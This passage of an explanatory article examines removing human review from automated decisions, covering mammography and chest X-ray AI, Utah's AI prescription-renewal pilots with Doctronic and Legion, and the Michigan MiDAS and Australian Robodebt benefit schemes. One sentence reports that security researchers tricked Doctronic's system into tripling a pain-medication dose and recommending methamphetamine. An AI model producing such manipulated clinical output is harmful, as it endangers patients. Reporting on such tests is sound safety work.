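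Vara's announcement gives no figures for the limits. The monitoring is probably good at catching a new machine or a sudden fault, and such problems do occur. When the British researchers connected Google's software to 12 live sites, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed from the old ones. A slow loss of accuracy is harder to see. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 12 cancers. If the software begins to clear one cancer in ten by mistake, the site will find about 11 a month on average, a drop far smaller than the usual monthly variation.

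### Who can approve the change

A certificate lets the maker sell a device for a stated use, but doesn't require anyone to use it that way. Vara's autonomous mode is on sale across Europe, and each country's screening guidelines will determine whether clinics can switch it on. MedTech Dive reports that the monitoring system helped Vara meet the European Union's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI. If so, a person can satisfy that requirement by overseeing a whole site without seeing each case.

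National rules can also prevent the use of a certified product. Nash and colleagues explain that Britain's regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign each report, so a hospital there can't lawfully let ChestLink report alone. Where the law allows it, the hospital still decides whether to buy the software and which patients it covers. Removing the doctor's review therefore requires several approvals, and a radiology department or screening programme can refuse even after a regulator has agreed.

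In the United States, the FDA has been cautious even about tools that leave the doctor in place. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the agency to exempt from review before sale some software that detects disease or prioritizes urgent cases. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). It also rejected the argument that clearance of one product shows a company can be trusted with the next (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). It instead pointed companies to plans in which it approves specified future changes in advance, which could ease the problem of software becoming outdated before its trials finish.

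The agency has been more encouraging about software that drafts reports. In June 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's tool for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). It gave the same status to a similar product from Harrison.ai in November. The status speeds up review but does not authorise a product. A radiologist who checks such drafts would be in much the same position as the permit clerk.

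### Radiologists' objections

Two American radiology societies, the ACR and the RSNA, asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that only identifies normal images. They argued that nobody had established criteria for showing that such software works equally well at different hospitals (Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). Their objection is still reasonable, since MASAI took place at one reading unit, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Testing the software on each hospital's own images, as Oxipit does, partly answers the objection if the tests include enough abnormal images.

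Radiologists also object that a normal image doesn't mean a healthy patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists called back 114 with scores from 1 to 9 because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Software that analyzes only the image can't take those symptoms into account. A clinic can reduce this risk by having a radiologist read the images of everyone who reports symptoms, whatever the score. Nash and colleagues propose letting the treating doctor request a radiologist's opinion on any X-ray.

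Radiologists would also lose routine practice, and trainees would see fewer normal images. To limit this, hospitals could keep some normal images in the reading queue, but they would then save less time.

These objections have to be weighed against the harm of waiting. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Without software, those patients may get their reports too late. That is a strong argument for using AI to move suspicious images to the front of the queue, but a weaker one for leaving normal images unread by a doctor, unless the hospital spends the time it saves on the other images. Patients also seem to see a difference. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

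Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that errors could go unseen. Hospitals usually find mistakes by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, which they can't do for an image that no radiologist has read. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images that the software has cleared. This could work well for chest X-rays, because if 1% of the cleared images are abnormal, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten abnormal ones. It would be much less useful for mammograms. If one cleared mammogram in 5,000 contains a cancer that a radiologist could find, reading 10,000 would turn up about two. A screening programme would learn more by matching its cleared mammograms against the national cancer registry, but the results could take two years, and the software would keep clearing mammograms in the meantime.

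## Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. At first, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, but the company and the state plan to withdraw that check in stages. Makers of diagnostic software must get approval from a medical regulator before their software can replace a doctor. Doctronic instead signed a contract with state officials, who agreed not to enforce some of Utah's rules.

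### What the system does and what it replaces

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The system is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

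People disagree about what a physician adds to a renewal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) holds that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, said that after six months he often finds a patient's history has changed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says in a policy memorandum that, in ordinary practice, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests and spends little time on each patient's recent tests, but it acknowledges that precise national data on this are limited. Nobody can say whether the AI alone would do better or worse without knowing how many unsafe renewals ordinary practices let through.

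### A contract that suspends the rules

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends some of its rules for a company for a limited time, to see how a new product performs before changing the law. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024 and put the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in charge. Companies from any industry can apply. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas among the other states with active sandboxes.

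The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Zach Boyd signed for the office as its director, Mark Steinagel for the state's Division of Professional Licensing as its head, and Matt Pavelle for Doctronic. For 12 months, extendable once by up to another 12, the division will not act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI decided. The office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

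The case for a sandbox, as for Tesla's small fleet in Austin, is that a limited trial produces evidence while containing the harm. A contract can also impose duties that no general law does, such as reporting monthly to the office and keeping to a fixed list of about 190 medicines. How much the state learns depends on the tests the contract sets.

### Three phases without pass marks

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
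|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure the share of requests that the AI approves, how often the AI and the physicians agree, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. Phase three adds speed and patient satisfaction.

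None of these benchmarks has a pass mark. A concordance rate of 85% would satisfy the written terms as well as one of 99%, so officials must judge when to reduce the physicians' role. The agreement also doesn't specify what would bring back prior review, such as a certain error rate in phase three.

It is unclear whether the figure of 250 is a total or applies to each drug class. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total, but Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine classes before leaving phase one, which would make at least 2,250. The agreement's drug list does sort the medicines into nine classes. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the difference.

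The stricter count is much better evidence. If only 12 of the first 250 patients take blood thinners and physicians find no mistakes in those 12 renewals, the AI could still be wrong in up to 22% of blood-thinner renewals, by the same 95% bound. The two news accounts also differ on whether a class can move ahead by itself or must wait for the other eight.

Reports of phase two don't match the agreement either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes this phase as a check of 10% of cases. Under that description, physicians would review about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' renewals instead of all of them.

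In phase three, at least 90% of renewals would no longer go through a physician. Under the agreement, an AI judge in Doctronic's own monitoring system reviews every patient interaction. The agreement doesn't set a standard for how many mistakes the judge must catch, or require a test of whether it misses the same mistakes as the system it grades. Pharmacists are a further check, because they receive each renewal labelled as AI-generated and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

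### The pass marks for Legion Health

Utah made a second agreement, with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. This one has pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000.

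Suppose that the AI's true concordance rate is *q*, meaning that a physician would agree with it on that share of all possible requests. If the cases are independent, its chance of passing the first test is the chance of four or fewer disagreements in 250:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, *k*) · (1 − *q*)ᵏ · *q*²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0 to 4

The second test works in the same way, with 1,000 cases and up to nine disagreements.

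| True concordance | Chance of passing the first test | Chance of passing the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Below 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The standard is above 98% agreement with physicians, so a system with 97% agreement should fail. About one such system in eight would pass the first test by luck. It would almost certainly fail the second test, but by then the AI would have been sending prescriptions without prior review, and physicians would disagree with about 30 of the 1,000 renewals or refusals. A system with 98% agreement has a 44% chance of passing the first test.

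Good systems can also fail the second test. A system with a true physician agreement rate of 99% would fail it more than half the time, and would pass both tests only about 41% of the time. Legion needs a true rate of about 99.5% to be reasonably sure of reaching the sampling stage.

Legion's standard is still a clear improvement on Doctronic's because outsiders can calculate what it takes to pass. But a pass mark for concordance gives the company a reason to prefer reviewers who seldom object, since a physician who approved everything without reading it would produce a perfect score.

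### How Doctronic's results depend on the counting rule

Before the launch, the main evidence for Doctronic's system was a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz were among the authors. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the founders concluded from these data that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and Utah's Department of Commerce was also impressed. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

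In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of renewals. Physicians and the AI agreed less often than in the study. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician then looked at the case. One or the other accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

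The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. But Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first physician had objected, so a second opinion could raise the AI's score but not lower it.

Suppose instead that two physicians had read every recommendation and that the second, like the first, had objected to 9%. Both objected to 3%, so at least one would have objected to 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%. If a renewal counted as correct only when both accepted it, 85% would count as correct.

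These rates all exclude the 28% of cases in which the AI declined to renew. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's clinical escalations and thought the rest were overly cautious. If the 69% holds for every case the AI declined, the first physician agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

| Counting rule | Agreement | Disagreements per 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
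| Either physician accepts the renewal | 97% | About 8 |
| First physician accepts the renewal | 91% | About 23 |
| Both physicians accept the renewal (estimate) | 85% | About 38 |
| First physician accepts the decision, whether to renew or to decline (estimate) | 85% | About 38 |

Legion's first test allows four disagreements, so Doctronic's system would probably fail it under any of these rules. The system would pass easily if it matched the 99.2% from the earlier study.

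That comparison may be unfair to Doctronic. Its two physicians disagreed on at least 6% of the recommended renewals, so even an excellent physician might not match a single reviewer more than 98% of the time. Legion's pass mark may be impossible to meet if one objection counts as a disagreement, and much easier if a second physician can overrule the first. A percentage in an agreement therefore means little unless the agreement specifies how many physicians review each case and how to count their objections.

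The severity of the disagreements matters too, because a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal was dangerous, and unnecessary escalations take up patients' time but seldom harm them. About three months into the pilot, the office reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale and found none above "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The office knew of no serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence yet that the pilot benefited patients.

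#### Who did the reviewing

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They queried one recommendation in eleven, so they didn't simply approve everything. But Doctronic wants to reduce human review, and it employed the people whose agreement would justify doing so. It also rated how serious their disagreements were. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would tend to miss a problem the AI had failed to ask about.

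Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. That could make the service more useful, but the earlier cases would then have come from a more cautious system than the one that would eventually operate without human review.

The state has since begun an independent review. Nonalgorithmic summarises figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. Ten volunteer clinicians are doing the review, without an official auditor. Independent clinicians are an improvement on company reviewers, but they will have the same difficulty if they see only the AI's notes.

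### Which phase the pilot has reached

According to KUER's figures, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The 72% in the May results is therefore probably a share of a narrower group, such as requests that got as far as a medical decision. The journalists also found 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of that group, too many to pass Legion's first test even under the most generous counting rule.

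The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. If Doctronic needs 250 renewals in each of nine classes, it had completed fewer than 600 of the required 2,250 by the end of September. At that pace, phase one would take almost three years, but the agreement can last only two. If it needs only 250 patients in total, Doctronic may already have reached that number.

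There is no sign that the state has since allowed phase two, so the physicians are probably still approving each renewal. The state has presumably extended the pilot, since the original 12 months ended in October and it was still running under an agreement on 1 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

The low volume would also weaken phase three. At fewer than 67 renewals a month, a 5–10% sample is about three to seven cases. If physicians read 40 renewals in a year and the system made a serious mistake in one of every 100, they would have a two in three chance of seeing no serious mistakes. The state could avoid this by setting a minimum number of cases instead of a percentage.

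### The medical board's objection

The medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, although the agreement provides for sending the board Doctronic's benchmark results. On 20 April 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. It argued that people with medical backgrounds should review all such proposals before the programmes start.

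About a month earlier, security researchers had announced that they had tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The pilot's system can't change doses and has hard stops against controlled substances.

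The state refused the suspension the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026). Boyd and Steinagel wrote that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board should have acted in a public meeting. They described the board as advisory. The legislature had given the AI policy office the power to waive rules, so the board had no veto. They also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that it included many of their suggested changes.

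The officials mainly argued that a physician was still approving every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what comes afterwards. The officials wrote that they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its "safety benchmarks", but the agreement gives no figure for what would count as missing one.

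A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the refill programme (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). They can judge whether the testing is sound, but deciding how many wrong blood-thinner renewals are tolerable takes medical knowledge. The AI policy office has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, which gives the doctors a say but apparently no power to stop the programme from changing phase.

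#### The federal government

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to all federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like state law, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. So no federal body has judged whether the evidence is good enough. The agency could still decide to intervene, and the agreement with Utah would not protect Doctronic if it did.

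### Missing records and risky medicines

Surescripts can show that a patient collected a medicine, but not whether their kidneys have since got worse. In August, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions noted in JAMA Internal Medicine that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion that rules "cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

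The AI policy office had considered this problem in its May memorandum. One option was to require access to the patient's health record, or a free video appointment with a clinician, before any renewal. The office recommended that Doctronic only encourage these steps and record why patients decline. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a requirement could shut out some of the people the service might help most. The office also noted that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

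It conceded that the comparison with pharmacists has limits, because a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know them. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, while Doctronic renews medicines for long-term conditions, in which changes over time matter most.

The office argues less convincingly that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the agreement's list, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant. The office also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and to require regular physician visits for people taking some other medicines.

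These proposals would make the pilot safer. They also support the medical board's complaint about the original review, because they came four months after the launch and followed public comments from members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards.

### Who pays for a mistake

The agreement doesn't waive a patient's right to sue, and it requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from the pilot. But Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and at $4 a renewal the limit would nearly always be $200.

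In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued. The JAMA Internal Medicine article still described terms that capped damages and required patients to go to arbitration individually. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but the insurance helps patients only if they can bring a successful claim.

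In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the school's Michelle Mello points out that courts have not worked out how liability for such systems should work, mostly because the question has not come before them. Removing the physician makes the question harder. A patient can hold the licensed person who approves a renewal in phase one responsible, but in phase three the named prescriber may never have seen the case.

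### Mello's critique and the state's next steps

Mello's wider critique, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), recognises that the pilot could improve access to medicines and has meaningful safeguards. Its main objections are that the pilot launched with little evidence of performance, and that nobody planned to evaluate it independently or publish Doctronic's own findings. It also warns that patients could lose a point of contact with their doctors, who use expiring prescriptions to bring them in for check-ups. Concordance can't measure that loss, because a physician may agree that a renewal is safe and still have wanted to see the patient.

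The state has since partly addressed two of these objections by publishing the five-month results and starting its review with volunteer clinicians. It did both after the AI had begun handling real requests.

Mello considers most of the medicines on the list low-risk but warns about "scope creep", in which approval of one use soon leads to many others. Utah has added pilots quickly. In October it approved three more that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots. It also signed contracts with organizations including two large health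 systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

#### A legal definition of review

On 24 November, the AI policy office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session and asked for comments. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would count review as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses each patient's output before the patient receives it and has the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so the reviews in Doctronic's second and third phases would not qualify. A company could run a system reviewed that way only under a sandbox agreement. No agreement could waive malpractice liability, and whoever controls the system could face a malpractice claim just as a healthcare provider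 could.

The draft also rules out review by clinicians who are overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case. Even phase one could fail this requirement, because a physician who approves a metformin renewal without seeing any kidney test results has the authority to reject it but may not have enough information to know when to.

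## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia

Michigan and Australia removed staff checks from decisions about benefits, and later reviews and lawsuits showed that both changes went badly. In Michigan, a computer decided whether people had committed unemployment fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. In Australia, a scheme charged people from 2015 to 2019 for welfare debts that many of them did not owe. Both governments spread a person's wages evenly over a long period, so they counted income in weeks when the person had earned nothing.

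### How Michigan's computer found fraud

People who claim unemployment benefits in Michigan report any work weekly, while employers report wages quarterly. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, checked the two sets of reports for mismatches. Bridge Michigan reports that the system's designers meant it to run without human oversight.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week from January until the middle of February, when her employer lays her off. She claims benefits for the rest of the quarter. Her employer reports wages of $6,500, and the agency divides them by 13 weeks. She now seems to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks for which she reported no earnings.

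According to claimants in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS then sent an online questionnaire and automatically found fraud if the person didn't answer within ten days. Many people had stopped claiming benefits by then and no longer checked their accounts. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits.

According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed to judge them, and state records suggest that a fault in importing data was the cause.

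### How much Michigan's staff helped

Michigan later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged but that had some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of those and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The whole review covered roughly 50,000 cases and 40,000 people.

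The error rate was about half as high in the cases that reached staff, but the agency didn't assign those cases at random. If 93 of every 100 accusations had been false in both groups to begin with, staff would have had to reject more than nine in ten of the false ones, and none of the true ones, to bring the error rate down to 47.5%. Reviewers in experiments catch a much smaller share of errors, so the cases that reached staff probably included more real fraud from the start.

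Staff were also unlikely to catch a mistake that was part of the agency's own method. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, but a clerk who followed it at the time would have confirmed the computer's error. If those reversals are not counted, the share of reversals falls from 47.5% to about 13%.

A reversal doesn't always mean the person was innocent. The agency reversed an averaging case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have worked while drawing benefits, but the agency had accused them without the evidence to show it.

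An official who investigated just ten of the computer's fraud findings, chosen at random, would have discovered the problem, because at least seven would almost certainly have been wrong.

### What Australia's officers had done

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify, reported in 2023 on the debt scheme run by Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink. The inquiry's overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times in *Report* (2023), describes how the department used to work. The department compared the income that recipients declared with tax records, and officers looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer read the file and asked the recipient about the difference. If that didn't explain it, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. Unlike the permit clerk,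 who checks a finished draft, these officers gathered the facts on which the decision depended.

Officers had sometimes averaged a person's yearly income, but only as a last resort, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Under the new scheme, the computer averaged whenever a person failed to supply better figures, and nobody asked the employer first. The commission accepts that two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly saw no difference in principle. The formula was the same, but the computer went on to use it in most cases rather than as a last resort.

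The officials' main reasons were scale and savings. According to an internal email from November 2014, 260,000 people had a mismatch for a single year, while staff could review about 30,000. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three years, and officials expected it to save A$1.2 billion. They also presented it as deregulation, because recipients and employers would have to supply fewer documents.

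The backlog was real, and some of the people in it had presumably been overpaid, but a mismatch doesn't prove an overpayment. The Royal Commission also points out that officers had already reviewed the largest mismatches from those years, which had probably yielded most of the money.

### A false debt for half a year's work

Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. (These rules are simpler than the real ones.) Anna works from July to December, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. She loses her job at New Year. For the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year, she receives the full benefit and truthfully reports no income, so she owes nothing.

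The tax office tells the department that she earned $26,000 in the year. The computer then calculates:

- Average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight
- Debt: $450 × 13 = $5,850

A 10% penalty brings the bill to $6,435. If Anna's employer had reported that she left in December, the computer would have spread her wages over only the months she worked and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the tax year. An officer who asked for her pay records would have seen the problem immediately.

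#### Who had to prove what

If Anna didn't reply, an officer under the old process could still get the facts from her employer, but the new process let the department charge her without them. The department still had the legal power to question employers, but it left recipients to disprove the debt.

That was often difficult because the scheme reached back about five years, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off them so that people would respond online. Replying did not always help. If Anna logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the computer would still average it and charge her.

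### Who proposed and approved the scheme

Staff in the department's compliance branch developed the idea during 2014. Welfare policy was the responsibility of a separate Department of Social Services. Its advisers wrote that November that averaging "does not accord with legislation", because the law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. In December its lawyers came to the same view, more cautiously, in a brief opinion.

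In February 2015, officials told two ministers in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February, one of the ministers, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, agreed that officials should develop it further. By 3 March, the draft for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would assess income as before. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March.

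The two inquiries disagree about how much the people involved knew. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had stopped relying on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found in March 2026 that two senior officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the policy department about averaging in 2015, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

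The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It reasoned that the plan was one of 51 in his budget submission, that ministers worked mainly from summaries by the finance department, and that he could rely on a checklist his officials had completed. In an early draft of that checklist, someone had answered "no" to whether the plan needed legislation, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about it. The committee approved the new way of raising debts on the basis of a document that left out how the computer would calculate them.

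### A launch without an error rate

Officials had some warning about accuracy. An internal analysis in late 2014 found that averaging increased debts by 13%, and in January 2015 a policy official warned that debts could be wrong in "a significant proportion of cases". But there is no sign that anyone measured how many people would be charged money they didn't owe. An overall increase of 13% could mean that every debt was slightly too high or, if all debts were the same size, that eight in nine were correct and the ninth was entirely false.

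The department could easily have checked how often the averaging formula produced a false debt. It had thousands of completed files, many of which presumably contained employers' pay records, and could have applied the formula to a few hundred of them.

The department ran pilots in 2015 but did not properly evaluate them before fully launching the online system in September 2016. Only about 40% of people in the pilots had made contact. The department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, so it could have expected about 12,000 people a week not to respond and to receive a debt based on averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, or 76% of those who had gone through the system.

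The government judged the scheme by how much it saved, which made these errors hard to see. The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Anna's false debt counts towards that total just as a real one does, while an officer who correctly found that she owed nothing would have cost money and saved none. Officials who rely on a savings target can therefore see when a system finds too few debts, but not when it finds too many.

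### Complaints as evidence

Complaints are a poor way to estimate an error rate, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to complain, and people who were never notified can't. An agency can dismiss complaints by arguing that they come mostly from the innocent. In Michigan, a state audit in February 2016 found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That 92% failure rate was almost the same as the 93% the state later found in decisions made by the computer alone. A second audit found that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time.

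Complaints are more useful for finding a faulty rule, since one well-argued case can be enough. Several members of Australia's appeals tribunal set debts aside because averaged income alone couldn't prove that a person owed anything. That reasoning applied to every debt the computer had raised from averaged income. The department corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

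By January 2017, newspapers had published many accounts of false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Karen Harfield, who was managing the rollout, testified that she suggested declaring a major incident and checking whether the original assumptions still held. By her account, her superior angrily refused and said that the decision was not Harfield's to make. A reinstatement trigger could have settled the question without her superior's agreement. For example, the department could have promised in advance that officers would resume their checks if the tribunal overturned more than one in ten of the averaged debts it reviewed.

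The department paused the online system that month to fix some of its problems. Officials gave the Ombudsman misleading explanations, and in April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. The department then resumed using the system, and ministers cited the report whenever critics questioned the scheme's legality.

### Court rulings, payouts and reforms

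Michigan stopped deciding unemployment fraud cases by computer in August 2015 and made the change binding in a federal court settlement, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

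The agency still worked poorly after it brought staff back. Waiting for a person to review a claim can harm an honest claimant almost as much as a wrong automated decision. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, after the pandemic surge in claims, and it had not paid the claims in nearly 80% of those cases.

In Australia, a law firm's draft advice in August 2018 concluded that the averaging was unlawful, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. The following year, two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a ruling. Then the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, in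 November 2019, and the court declared that averaged tax data was not enough to prove a debt. That month, the government also stopped raising debts on that basis alone.

The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. A first class action settled for A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another settlement, of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the whole package was meant to save. According to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026), the company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share. In September,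 Parliament passed a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, so that compensation wouldn't reduce anyone's benefits.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also recommended that agencies explain in plain language how such systems work, give people a clear way to seek review, and open the underlying rules to independent experts. Other recommendations require budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether the proposals need new legislation. The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and by February 2026 it had put the rules on legal advice into effect. These rules would have made it much harder to hide the 2014 advice from Cabinet. But none of the recommendations requires an agency to measure a system's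 error rate before launch, or to set an error rate at which officers must take over again.

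## Product risk checks at Meta and code review in software companies

The people Michigan and Australia wrongly accused could go to court, but a company's users may never learn that it has stopped checking its products. The company usually needs nobody's permission to stop. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began automating much of its product risk review. Software companies face a similar choice about code review, because AI now writes code faster than engineers can read it.

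### What Meta changed

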